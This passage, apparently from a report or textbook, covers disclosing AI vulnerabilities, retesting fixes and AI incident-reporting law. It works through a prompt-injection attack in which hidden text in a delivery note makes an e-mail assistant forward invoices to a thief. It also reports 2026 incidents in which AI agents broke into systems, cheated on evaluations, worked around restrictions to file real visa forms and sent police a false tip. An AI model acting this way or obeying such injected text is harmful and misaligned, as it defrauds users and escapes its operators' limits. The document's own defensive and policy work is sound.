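The missing due date is the most common fault but the least expensive, and the rare deletions cost more than twice as much. The ranking by cost is uncertain, though, because the confirmed range of 0.4% to 2.8% means the false bank details could cost between €20,000 and €140,000 a month. At the lower end, the deletions would cost the most. The number of fraudulent e-mails is also a guess before release, and it could rise sharply once criminals learn that the attack works.

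Expected loss is a poor way to rank faults that could kill people or help someone build a weapon, because these harms have no sensible price and even one successful attack may be too many. It is better to group faults by the worst harm they could plausibly cause, and to use the rate and the cost of the attack only to rank faults within each group. A mailbox deletion that the deployer can reverse from a backup belongs in a lower group than one it can't. If a fault in the highest group produces no failures in 1,000 trials, its failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (the 95% upper bound), which may be a good reason to remove the tool that makes the harm possible.

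## Reporting a vulnerability and checking the fix

Suppose an outside researcher subscribes to the e-mail assistant and finds a more effective attack than the first tester did. She hides the instruction in an attached delivery note. She sends 200 different notes to her own test mailbox, once each, and the assistant forwards invoices in 40 trials (20%). She has to convince the deployer that the fault is real, work out who else needs to know, and later check whether the repair worked.

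### Reproducing the finding

The researcher should first repeat the attack from a new account, because old messages in the first mailbox may have contributed to the failures. It also helps to have a colleague repeat it using only her written instructions, which will reveal any step she left out.

The deployer will then try to reproduce the attack and may give up early. An attack that works 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). An engineer used to ordinary software bugs could easily close the report as "not reproducible".

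Software companies have a well-tested process for such reports, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder tells the vendor privately, so the vendor has time to fix the fault before the public hears about it. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, argue that this process fits AI only partly. Many AI faults, such as bias, are not security vulnerabilities. Users also expect a model to make some mistakes, so one bad output may mean little. For example, a report of an easy way to evade a spam filter is much more useful than a report of one message it missed. But some failures are unacceptable even once, and sending a customer's invoices to a thief is surely one of them.

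Both sides can exploit this uncertainty. A vendor can reject a valid report by claiming the system is within its normal error rate, a claim outsiders can't check. A reporter can pick a few damning examples from a system that works well. Cattell and colleagues therefore proposed that developers document what each model is for and that an independent panel settle disputes. Longpre and colleagues describe a trial of the idea at the DEF CON 32 security conference, where participants prepared statistically valid reports and a panel ruled on disagreements. Outside such an event, a panel can help only if the developer agrees to accept its rulings.

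The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), a public catalogue of AI failures, grades the evidence instead. AVID calls a report based on one or a few samples an "issue", and one based on several incidents an "advisory". A "measurement" includes data and a metric, and a "detection" is a measurement that crosses a critical threshold or passes a statistical test. The researcher's 40 failures in 200 trials are at least a measurement, while a single screenshot would have been an issue.

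### Writing the report

The twelve reporting forms that Longpre and colleagues compared differ widely in length. OpenAI's security form has four required fields, while the form of CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, has 18 to 20. Companies that receive reports want more detail, but testers warn that long forms put people off. For a model fault, these entries are worth the effort:

| Field | The researcher's entry | Why the recipient needs it |
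|---|---|---|
| Product, model and version | Assistant 2.4 on the web, 3–5 March, Spain; model unknown | The fault may disappear or change with an update |
| Settings | Defaults, with forwarding switched on | Other settings may hide the fault |
| Inputs and steps | One short example, then all 200 notes | Engineers can repeat the test |
| Session identifiers | Time and session number of each trial | The deployer can find the trials in its logs |
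| Tries and failures | 40 of 200, confirmed in the sent folder | Engineers know how many attempts they need |
| Expected behaviour | Summarise the note and send nothing | The entry identifies the rule that the assistant broke |
| Attacker's access | Can send e-mail to a customer | Attacks that need no login are more urgent |
| Harm | Test invoices only; fraud is possible | Actual and possible harm need different responses |
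| Other models affected | 9 of 50 on a competitor's assistant | Other companies may need a warning |
| Publication plans | Nobody else told; proposes 60 days | An imminent publication changes the priority |

Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that the last entry was critical, yet only two of the forms included it. The researcher should mark an entry "unknown" rather than guess. For example, few outsiders can tell whether training data or the deployer's instructions caused a fault. It also helps to rate harm to one person separately from harm to society, because flattery that hardly affects one user could be serious across millions.

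Some evidence can be illegal to hold or send, such as sexual images of children, including synthetic ones. Of the twelve forms, only the AI Incident Database's included guidance on this. Testers who come across such material should follow the instructions of the authority or hotline that handles it and keep it out of the ordinary report.

A good report is also short. In July 2026, the CVE Program, which numbers software vulnerabilities, held a public forum on AI-assisted discovery. The forum notes include complaints about long AI-written reports, duplicates and invented faults (CVE Program, 2026). Speakers asked for just enough detail to reproduce the problem, with a working demonstration and, where possible, a proposed fix.

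### Notifying everyone who can act

The deployer can switch off forwarding immediately, while the developer can train the model to resist hidden instructions. If the attack also works on a competitor's model, no single company is responsible for the flaw. Each company should be responsible for the part it can change, with a neutral coordinator managing the timetable. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University already plays this coordinating role for software and accepts reports about AI systems.

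Recipients do not pass reports on by default, so the researcher has to contact each company herself. Finding the right form also takes work. Google, for instance, defines four kinds of prompt attack but accepts only three in its vulnerability programme.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends disclosure centres that label each report and pass it to subscribers. For example, Meta might subscribe to reports labelled "Llama 3.3", and a government agency to reports about cybersecurity. FLARE-AI, an open-source form built by Longpre and colleagues, also distributes reports. Following an earlier proposal from 2025, it accepts every kind of flaw, not only security problems. The reporter first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The form then shows only the relevant fields, six of which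 are compulsory. It produces a file that other software can read and sends it to the developers, agencies and databases the reporter selects.

FLARE-AI does not store reports by default, so it has no central collection of unfixed flaws for attackers to steal. Security researchers used real flaws to test early versions, but nobody has yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster fixes.

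### The legal risk to outside testers

Reporting a vulnerability also usually tells the company who has been attacking its product, since only three of the twelve forms allowed anonymous reports. The Federation of American Scientists warned in a 2024 proposal that leading companies' terms of service prohibited safety research, so testers risked a ban or legal action. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* examined seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection. It adds that companies often suspend researchers who report flaws.

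Two American laws add to testers' legal risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act penalises unauthorised access to computers, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts bypassing the technical locks on copyrighted works. Security research has some legal protection, but the US Copyright Office did not grant an exemption for wider AI research, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. A tester who bypasses encryption to look for racial bias may therefore have less protection than one who looks for a security hole.

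The usual proposal is a safe harbour, which is a promise not to punish people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules. HackerOne, which runs reporting programmes for companies, launched one for AI research in January 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor*, 2026). It builds on a widely adopted version for ordinary software (Help Net Security, *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*). But a company can make this promise only for itself, so it can't bind a prosecutor or another company whose data the tester happens to reach.

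Companies may reasonably worry that criminals will call themselves researchers. Clear rules reduce this risk, because a company can still act against anyone who breaks them. The researcher in the example used her own mailbox and fake invoices, and sent the stolen copies to herself. She should also get written permission where she can, and stop if she sees anyone else's data.

### Whether a model fault can get a CVE number

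Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public list of software vulnerabilities, each numbered so that everyone can refer to the same fault. MITRE, a non-profit, maintains the list with CISA's backing, and authorised organisations assign the numbers.

Faults in AI applications can already have vulnerability records. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists one for GitLab, a platform for software developers, where an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. The record gives the affected versions, so customers know whether they need to update.

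A CVE number is much harder to justify for the model itself. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* proposes two tests: whether the model failed at its intended task in a way that broke a security guarantee, and whether the problem is specific enough to this model that a number would help users fix it. NVIDIA argues that problems in models almost never meet these tests, because jailbreaks exploit the normal working of models in general. It allows one possible exception, for deliberately poisoned weights. The model with the "harbour lantern" backdoor would fit, since a number would help other people identify and delete that exact file.

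OpenAI's CVE policy for its own products similarly excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses, and directs them to other channels (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI generally assigns CVE numbers to faults in software it distributes but not to faults on its own servers. Microsoft and Google do publish CVEs for some cloud faults that require no action from customers, a practice the CVE Board has discussed. The e-mail assistant's fault might therefore get a number from one company but not from another.

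By October 2025, the CVE Program's AI working group had drafted a playbook covering malicious model files and prompt injection, and had told the CVE Board (2025) that most problems arise in applications rather than in models. The July 2026 forum produced no clear consensus on wider changes to the programme.

Some recent CVE work concerns vulnerabilities that AI systems find, rather than vulnerabilities in the AI systems themselves. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would let AI companies assign CVE numbers to vulnerabilities their tools discover in other suppliers' software. The companies must provide reproducible evidence, have a person check it, and notify the supplier before publication. If the supplier has no numbering authority, the AI company may publish a record after 72 hours unless another authority already has.

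CISA supports a larger role for AI companies in the CVE program, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026), but it is worried about the volume of vulnerabilities. "We cannot treat every vulnerability the same way," CISA official Cerkovnik says in Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’*.

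NIST endorses coordinated disclosure in its Cybersecurity Framework. It also runs the National Vulnerability Database, which combines CVE records with standard product names, types of weakness and severity scores. A jailbreak without a CVE would normally have no entry there.

AVID accepts many of the failures that CVE leaves out. In *What's New in AVID*, Majumdar announces 277 new reports but says the database will add no new "vulnerabilities" for now because the field has not agreed on a definition. The 277 reports include published CVEs and scanner results, so not all are new discoveries.

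NVIDIA is right that a CVE number for one model is a poor way to describe a weakness that most models share. But people who defend products need a common name for an attack, even when nobody can offer a patch. An AVID report can provide that name, though a company whose security software reads only CVE records won't see it. The researcher should therefore ask the deployer for a CVE for the application, which let a stranger's file trigger forwarding, and report the model's behaviour to AVID.

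### Agreeing when to publish

Early publication lets other deployers protect themselves and puts pressure on the company responsible. Longpre and colleagues cite research finding that disclosure greatly sped up patches for ordinary software. But an attacker can copy a working prompt from a report and may need no technical skill to use it.

OpenAI asks people who report a vulnerability not to disclose it until the company has a solution or sufficient mitigation, and then agrees on a timetable with them. Its policy sets no deadline. An open-ended delay is a particular problem for prompt injection, which may never have a complete fix, so it is better to agree on a disclosure date at the start and extend it only for a stated reason.

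An invented example shows what the choice depends on. Suppose 100 deployers have the fault, a fix takes 60 days, and 80 deployers would switch off forwarding as soon as they heard about it. If few attackers know the method, each exposed deployer has a 0.1% chance of an attack per day. Once attackers have the working text, the chance rises to 2%. The expected numbers of attacks over the 60 days are:

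| Choice | Few attackers know the method | Attackers already use it |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent until the fix | 6 | 120 |
| Publish everything on day 7 | 22 | 35 |
| Publish a warning without the working text on day 7 | 2 | 35 |

If 100 deployers use a vulnerable model and get no warning before it is fixed on day 60, their total exposure is 6,000 deployer-days. A warning on day 7 that leads 80 of them to protect themselves immediately cuts the total to 1,760 (100 × 7 + 20 × 53). Publishing the full details of the attack on day 7 would reduce exposure by the same amount, but it would make each remaining day more dangerous if few people already knew about the attack.

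The early warning is the best choice here, or tied for best, because most deployers can act on it. It should name the affected products and tell deployers to switch off forwarding for messages from outsiders, but leave out the delivery notes. If attackers could work out the method from the warning, the 2 in the table would rise towards 22. If deployers had no way to protect themselves, a warning would achieve much less. Evidence of real attacks is a good reason to bring the date forward.

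### Fixing the fault and testing again

The deployer trains a filter on the 200 delivery notes and releases version 2.5. On the same notes, failures fall from 40 (20%) to 4 (2%). Because the filter was trained on these notes, this 90% drop doesn't show that the update blocks 90% of attacks in general.

The filter may have learned only what those notes look like, so the retest needs new inputs from somebody who has not seen how the fix works.

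The deployer asks a colleague to write 200 new notes with the same aim. Version 2.5 forwards invoices in 24 of those trials, or 12%. If the two sets were equally difficult for the new version, a gap this large would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. The 2% is therefore a poor estimate of how often new attacks will succeed.

It would also be wrong to say that the update reduced failures on new attacks from 20% to 12%, because the 20% came from different notes. The deployer has to run the new notes on version 2.4 as well:

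- If version 2.4 also fails 24 times, there is no sign that the update helps against new wording.
- If version 2.4 fails 44 times (22%), the update has reduced failures by about 10 percentage points, with a 95% range of roughly 3 to 17.

The deployer can compare the model before and after the fix only if it has kept the old version. Cattell and colleagues point out that outsiders often can't reproduce a fault in a hosted model after the company has changed it, so the researcher may be unable to make the comparison herself.

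Until someone runs that comparison, the deployer can accurately write: "Version 2.5 forwarded invoices in 2% of trials with the reported notes, down from 20%. With 200 newly written notes, it still did so in 12% of trials (95% range: 8% to 17%). The vulnerability remains open." Calling the fault "fixed" would be misleading, because at 12% an attacker who sends 20 independent variations has about a 92% chance of at least one success.

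Like the original scan, the retest should include ordinary work, in this case genuine delivery notes and forwards that customers want. Once engineers have used the new notes to improve the filter, the next retest needs a fresh set.

A better fix is for the program to block all forwarding while the assistant handles a stranger's message. The deployer should then rerun all 400 notes and check the tool log. Even one forwarded invoice would mean the block has a bug. Engineers can also read the code to confirm that every forwarding request goes through the block, which is stronger evidence than a low failure rate. The deployer can then close the report for its own product, but the developer should keep its report open because the model still follows hidden instructions and another company's product may let it send mail.

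## Deciding which AI incidents must be reported, and how soon

Some laws require a company whose AI system has harmed somebody to inform a named authority within a fixed number of days, whereas the researcher who found the delivery-note attack could choose whom to tell and when. But these laws cover very little. In 2026, it emerged that AI agents had broken into a company, broken into a government portal, filed real visa applications and sent police a false tip about a murder. None of these four events clearly triggered a duty to report under an AI law.

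### Who must report, and about what

| Definition | Who reports | To whom | Near misses | Harm needed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Nobody; its monitor collects news articles | Nobody | No, these are "hazards" | Actual harm of a listed kind | None |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone, voluntarily | The database's reviewers | Yes | Alleged harm or near harm | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, sometimes deployers | National authorities | No | A "serious incident" (Article 3) | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 |
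| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | EU AI Office | No | A "serious incident" (Article 3) | "Without undue delay" |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | One kind only | Death, injury or catastrophe, with one exception | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Frontier developers | An office in the Department of Financial Services | As in California | As in California | 72 hours |

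Sidhu and colleagues point out that the laws define narrower terms instead of using the general word "incident". Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Only the last category has no threshold of seriousness. A hiring program that illegally rejects a few older applicants could therefore qualify, while one that loses an employer a few thousand euros probably would not.

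Article 73 applies this definition to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The EU's Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 should have little practical effect until those dates. The postponement does not affect Article 55, which covers the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Article 55 sets no reporting deadline in days, but the voluntary Code of Practice for these models sets several, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

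California's SB 53 requires reports of four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Somebody gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
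- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to produce such behaviour.

Only the fourth kind requires no harm. New York has adopted the same definition, dropping an earlier threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Illinois has also passed a safety law, SB 315, which KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes as the first in the country to require third-party safety auditors. As of May 2026, *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* found no jurisdiction beyond the EU, California and New York that required AI incident reporting.

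### When the clock starts

The deadlines in these laws generally start when the company learns of the incident. The four events of 2026 show how long it can take a company to find out.

| Event | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the affected organisation or the public knew | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July; OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July | 10 days |
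| An OpenAI agent exploits Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | By 10 September | The government learned on 10 September | 84 days |
| An Anthropic model files 20 US visa applications | 19 in August, one in May | Late September | The State Department learned on 8 October | Over four months for the May application |
| An Anthropic model sends Philadelphia police a false tip | 18 July | 28 September | Police learned on 7 October | 81 days |

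OpenAI's August technical report gives the dates when the attack happened and when OpenAI discovered it, and Anthropic dates OpenAI's public disclosure to 21 July. The dates of the visa applications are less certain. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, gives the months but no years. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026), a partisan commentary, puts 19 of the 20 applications in August 2025 and the other in May 2026. If that is right, the oldest applications went unnoticed for more than a year.

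The police called the delay "unacceptable", according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and another nine to tell the police. Those nine days would have met California's 15-day deadline, had the law applied, but missed New York's 72-hour deadline. A 24-hour deadline would have shortened the 81-day delay by only eight days, because it would have started when Anthropic noticed the tip.

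A shorter deadline can also discourage a company from looking for incidents, since the deadline only starts to run when it finds one. Lawmakers who want earlier notice therefore need to require monitoring as well. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

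### How the definitions apply to the four events

The Hugging Face breach would count as an incident for the AI Incident Database and almost certainly for the OECD. The OECD monitor has already covered similar break-ins by Anthropic's models. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (OECD, 2026) classes them as an incident on the grounds that a malfunction directly caused unauthorised access. An AI system writes the monitor's entries, which are not official OECD views.

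California is a harder case. Nobody died, and there was no sign of a billion dollars in damage, so only the fourth kind of critical safety incident could apply. OpenAI said its agents were looking for secret information that would let them cheat on the evaluation. Cheating on a developer's test arguably deceives the developer, and a test of hacking skill is not obviously "designed to elicit" cheating. A report would still have required evidence of materially greater catastrophic risk, which the law leaves to judgement. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, reports that California officials decided the breach fell below the threshold. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, considers the omission a mistake.

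OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but it may have done so out of caution rather than because Article 55 required it. The duty to report would depend on whether the break-in caused serious harm to property or breached obligations that protect rights, such as privacy.

The Medicare portal incident raises the same question more sharply because the portal is a health data service. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) calls the incident the first known case of an AI agent exploiting a government website. If the agent saw patients' records, the OECD could count that as a violation of their rights. If it only got past a login page, the event looks more like a hazard. Neither version would meet California's definition unless the agent deceived the developer or someone was physically injured. Australia had no AI incident law, so its government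 depended on OpenAI choosing to tell it.

**The visa applications** probably caused no harm that either legal definition recognises. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form. When that form failed to load or the model closed it by accident, the model found the real website and submitted the form there. The State Department processed none of the applications. The OECD would probably call this a hazard at most. The AI Incident Database could accept it as near harm, but a reviewer would have to say what harm nearly occurred, and wasted staff time would be a weak answer.

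The false tip is a better example of a near miss. Claude Haiku 4.5, working through example tasks on random web pages, wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched a description, although the page described no suspect. The website's spam filter caught the message before it reached investigators. If it had got through, it could have diverted a murder investigation or drawn attention to an innocent person. The AI Incident Database's definition would cover this near miss, while the OECD would call it a hazard.

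The fourth California category would not apply because the tip deceived the police, not Anthropic. Haiku, Anthropic's small model, may also not be large enough to count as a frontier model under SB 53. Even ordinary criminal law doesn't fit the case well. Geo News notes that Pennsylvania's offence of giving police a false report applies to "a person" who knows that he has no information.

### The White House demand for notification

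On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. Its other leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Pentagon official Emil Michael, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Five days later, the same day Anthropic published its report on the visa forms and other cases, the Force said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair the harm, and that the process was "not optional". The Polish broadcaster RMF24 also reports a warning that the government would not tolerate late reports.

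This wording resembles a legal rule, but the statement had no evident basis in law and cited no penalties or means of enforcement. It also didn't define an incident or explain when "immediately" begins. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a Slovenian newspaper article, notes that no US federal law or regulation requires AI developers to report safety incidents and that the Force is not a regulator. The voluntary accord that six technology companies had signed in September sets no deadlines and doesn't require them to notify regulators.

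A company that ignores the statement still takes a risk. The FTC can act against unfair and deceptive business practices, and its chairman helps lead the Force. The government is also a customer and could require reporting in its contracts. A developer could reasonably treat the statement as a strong request from officials who could cause it problems, but listing the statement in a tracker as a mandatory reporting law would be a mistake.

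The Force then began to design a process (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). At its first formal meeting, in mid-October, it put Michael in charge of designing a way for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The next day, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and test AI agents.

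These practices contain the most useful new definition, that of a "control incident". National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises it as significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise the explicit or implicit limits its operator has set, even if no outsider is harmed. A "control near-miss" is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

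The Hugging Face breach easily fits this definition. Hoefer thinks the visa applications also look much like a control incident, though one could dispute whether twenty incomplete forms are "significant". The police tip is less clear. The model's instructions prohibited logging in or sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Whoever classifies the tip has to decide whether the model was implicitly barred from sending false evidence to the police, and most people would say it was.

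The definition also excludes actions an agent takes because of a prompt injection, since the agent is following an attacker's instructions and its actions are not "uninstructed". The theft of the bakery's invoices would be a cybersecurity incident, not a control incident. This distinction helps investigators look for the right cause, but a company that collected only control incidents would miss the attack in which its own product did the most damage.

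By November, the government had moved towards offering incentives. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Force officials at a White House meeting urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cyber incidents for 12 months. The officials feared that existing policies discouraged companies from sharing information. Michael was still working on reporting protocols with the companies, and no binding rule had followed the October statement.

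Congress could create a federal reporting requirement. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a bipartisan discussion draft in the House that would require large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to CAISI and would override state laws on model development for three years. If the draft passed in that form, developers might have to file with one federal body instead of several states, but the gain in coverage would depend on how Congress defined a critical safety incident.

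### What a company should check after an incident

A company that looks only at AI laws can easily miss its most important reporting deadline. Privacy and cybersecurity rules may apply whether or not an AI system was involved, and they often allow less time than AI laws do.

1. Record when the event happened, when anybody first noticed it, and when somebody realised that an AI system was involved. These may be three different days.
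2. List each company's role, the places where it sells the product, and the places where people suffered harm.
3. Check AI laws first, then privacy, cybersecurity and industry rules, and finally contracts.
4. Work to the shortest deadline. Send what is known, mark the rest as unknown, and add to the report later.
5. Tell the people affected even if no law requires it, since they may still be able to limit the damage.

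Suppose the attacker in the e-mail example stole the invoices from a bakery in Spain. The assistant is not a high-risk system, so Article 73 does not apply. The deployer is not covered by Article 55 or SB 53 because it did not develop the model. The model's developer might have to report the theft under Article 55, but a loss of €38,000 is unlikely to count as serious harm to property.

However, the invoices contain names and contact details, so the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires the deployer to tell the bakery about the leak without undue delay. The bakery then generally has 72 hours to inform the data protection authority, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the deployer confirms the leak and tells the bakery at 10 a.m. on a Monday, the bakery's report is due by 10 a.m. on Thursday. The bakery therefore has the strictest deadline of all, although it is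 a small business that knows nothing about language models, and its report may never mention AI.

American organisations may soon have a similar duty when an AI agent breaks into their systems. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) will require many organisations in 16 sectors to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* gives the proposed deadline as 72 hours after an organisation reasonably believes an incident has occurred. The rule was still under White House review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form*. The victim would have to report the incident, but may not know that the intruder was another company's test agent. A tracker could therefore receive a prompt report of the break-in and not learn until much later that it was an AI incident.

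### How broad the duty should be

The main argument for a narrow reporting duty is that every report takes work to write and read. CISA acknowledges that many comments on CIRCIA asked for a lighter burden, clearer definitions and better alignment with other federal rules. A large developer can hire people to handle reporting, but a small deployer would probably have to take an engineer away from fixing the fault.

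Too many reports can also hide the important ones. In the EU, reports of serious incidents trigger individual investigations. Suppose a broad rule produced 2,000 reports of near misses a month, and each led to a 20-hour investigation. The agency would need 40,000 hours a month, or about 250 full-time investigators, which no agency is likely to get. If a person instead spent ten minutes sorting each report and chose 2% for investigation, seven or eight people could do the work, since sorting would take about 333 hours and the 40 investigations another 800.

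A broad reporting duty is practical only if most reports are short and most don't lead to an individual investigation. It would be sensible to require a prompt, detailed report for serious harm and for agents that break into outside systems, and a brief monthly report for everything else. The sorting step will overlook some important cases, but a rule that excludes near misses would leave all of those unreported.

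The legal risk is harder to remove. Hoefer notes that a candid report may show what engineers knew and which safeguards failed, which helps a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as it helps other developers. A company that fears a lawsuit will write as little as the law allows. GovAI recommends testing safe harbours that reward early and honest reports. This protection would work best if it covered only what a company says in a timely report. If it also removed liability for the harm itself, victims would bear the losses so that others could learn from the reports.

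Near misses are the strongest reason for a broader reporting duty. The tip to the Philadelphia police and the visa applications did little damage, partly because of a spam filter and a department that did not process incomplete forms, but both exposed weaknesses worth knowing about. The visa applications fit a pattern Anthropic calls "persistence," in which Claude can't finish a task as given and works around the restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic sees this pattern in most of the cases it disclosed. The tip was a different failure, in which Claude appears to have been writing example content for its task and sent it through a live police form. Several small cases may show a developer a general problem before a serious incident occurs. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that, as a result, Anthropic restricted some kinds of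 internet access during testing.

Some harms are serious only when added together. In the earlier comparison of faults, leaving a due date out of a summary cost €2 each time and €12,000 a month across all the deployer's customers. If 500 other products had the same fault and a similar number of users, the total would be about €6 million a month. No single omission would be worth reporting, so a law that applied its threshold to each event separately would never cover the fault. A monthly total of customer complaints by type would cover it.

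Reporting rules are even harder to set for failures that involve several AI systems. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) criticise the European Commission's draft guidelines for Article 73 for assuming that one system causes one incident. They cite Germany's fuel market, where pricing programs reacted to each other and prices rose without any agreement between the sellers. They also describe a cyberattack in which state-linked attackers divided the work into tasks that each looked harmless to Claude.

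In the fuel example, it's hard to say which seller should report, because each program did what its owner wanted and each owner could see only its own prices. A wider definition would not give them the missing information. An outsider, such as a consumer group or a competition authority, could compare all the prices and notice the pattern. Fernández Ashman and colleagues therefore want users, researchers and whistleblowers to have their own confidential way to report, which the draft guidelines did not provide. For this kind of failure, letting more people report would probably help more than a stricter duty on each company.

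The proposals for change differ most over tests and near misses. OpenAI's amendment to SB 53 would cover the Hugging Face breach because it involved another organisation's security. It would probably cover the Medicare case for the same reason, if that happened during training or evaluation. It would not cover the visa forms or the police tip, because the model submitted public forms and bypassed no security controls. GovAI wants mandatory reports to include near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, so its version could cover all four cases. It also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases.

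California has not yet chosen between them. On 18 November, Governor Newsom published recommendations to expand incident reporting and let the state order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The limits in SB 53 remain until the legislature changes them, so a developer whose agent sends another false tip can still decide whether to tell the state.

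## Designing the incident report: what data can be obtained

A duty to report achieves little if the form requires information people can't find out. Suppose the bakery's owner opens a government form with required fields for the model's version, its architecture and the root cause of the failure. She knows only that her sent folder contains three invoices she never sent. She will leave most of the form blank, guess, or give up. The form's designers have to decide what the information is for, then ask each person only for what that person can find out.

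### What the form is for

Wei and Heim list seven choices in designing a reporting system, starting with the policy goal. The goal affects most of the others, such as who submits reports and what happens after one arrives. Sidhu and colleagues write that a report could flag an incident that deserves investigation, provide enough detail to establish the causes, or help reveal patterns across many incidents.

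A form that only flags incidents can be very short. It has to record what happened, how bad it was, which product was involved and whom to call. Establishing causes requires logs and technical details, which take far longer to collect.

Suppose an agency receives 2,000 reports a month and investigates 40 of them. If every reporter spends four hours on a detailed form, the total is 8,000 hours, only 160 of them spent on reports the agency investigates. If every reporter spends ten minutes on a short notice and only those behind the 40 investigated reports fill in the detailed form, the total is about 490 hours. The agency loses some detail about the other 1,960 incidents, so the short notice should include the few fields the agency needs to spot patterns, with fixed answer choices.

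### Four templates

The OECD's template is the broadest. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, began with 88 possible criteria from four existing resources, including the AI Incident Database and a portal for product recalls. They kept the ten criteria that appeared in at least three of the four and added 19 that filled gaps. Only seven of the resulting 29 are compulsory:

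- a title
- a description
- how the AI system is related to the incident
- information about the person submitting the report
- supporting material
- severity
- the type of harm

A complete report can therefore omit the date, the country, the product and the company. For example, the description "An AI assistant leaked invoices", a newspaper link and a few ticked boxes would be enough. That makes it easy for anyone to report, but people tracking incidents could struggle to tell whether two such reports describe the same event. The framework does allow national authorities to make more criteria compulsory.

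One of the seven is also hard for an outsider to answer. The bakery's owner would have to say whether the assistant was a direct cause or a contributing factor, or whether the problem was human error, among other options.

*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), from CSET, lists components for a mandatory reporting system, but the list is also intended to inform voluntary and citizen reports. Sidhu and colleagues compared the European Commission's templates for the AI Act, which were drafts at the time, with the other two, then proposed their own template.

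| | Perset and colleagues (OECD) | Dixon and Frase (CSET) | European Commission | Sidhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | First known occurrence, optional | A timeline | Start, end and detection | Start, end and detection, each marked known, estimated or unknown |
| AI system | Name and version optional; also autonomy and breadth of use | Detailed technical documents | Database ID, serial or batch number, software version | Model name and version compulsory |
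| Harm | Type and severity compulsory, amounts optional | Severity, including how often the harm occurs and whether anyone can remedy it | Core types and severity | Type compulsory, amounts optional |
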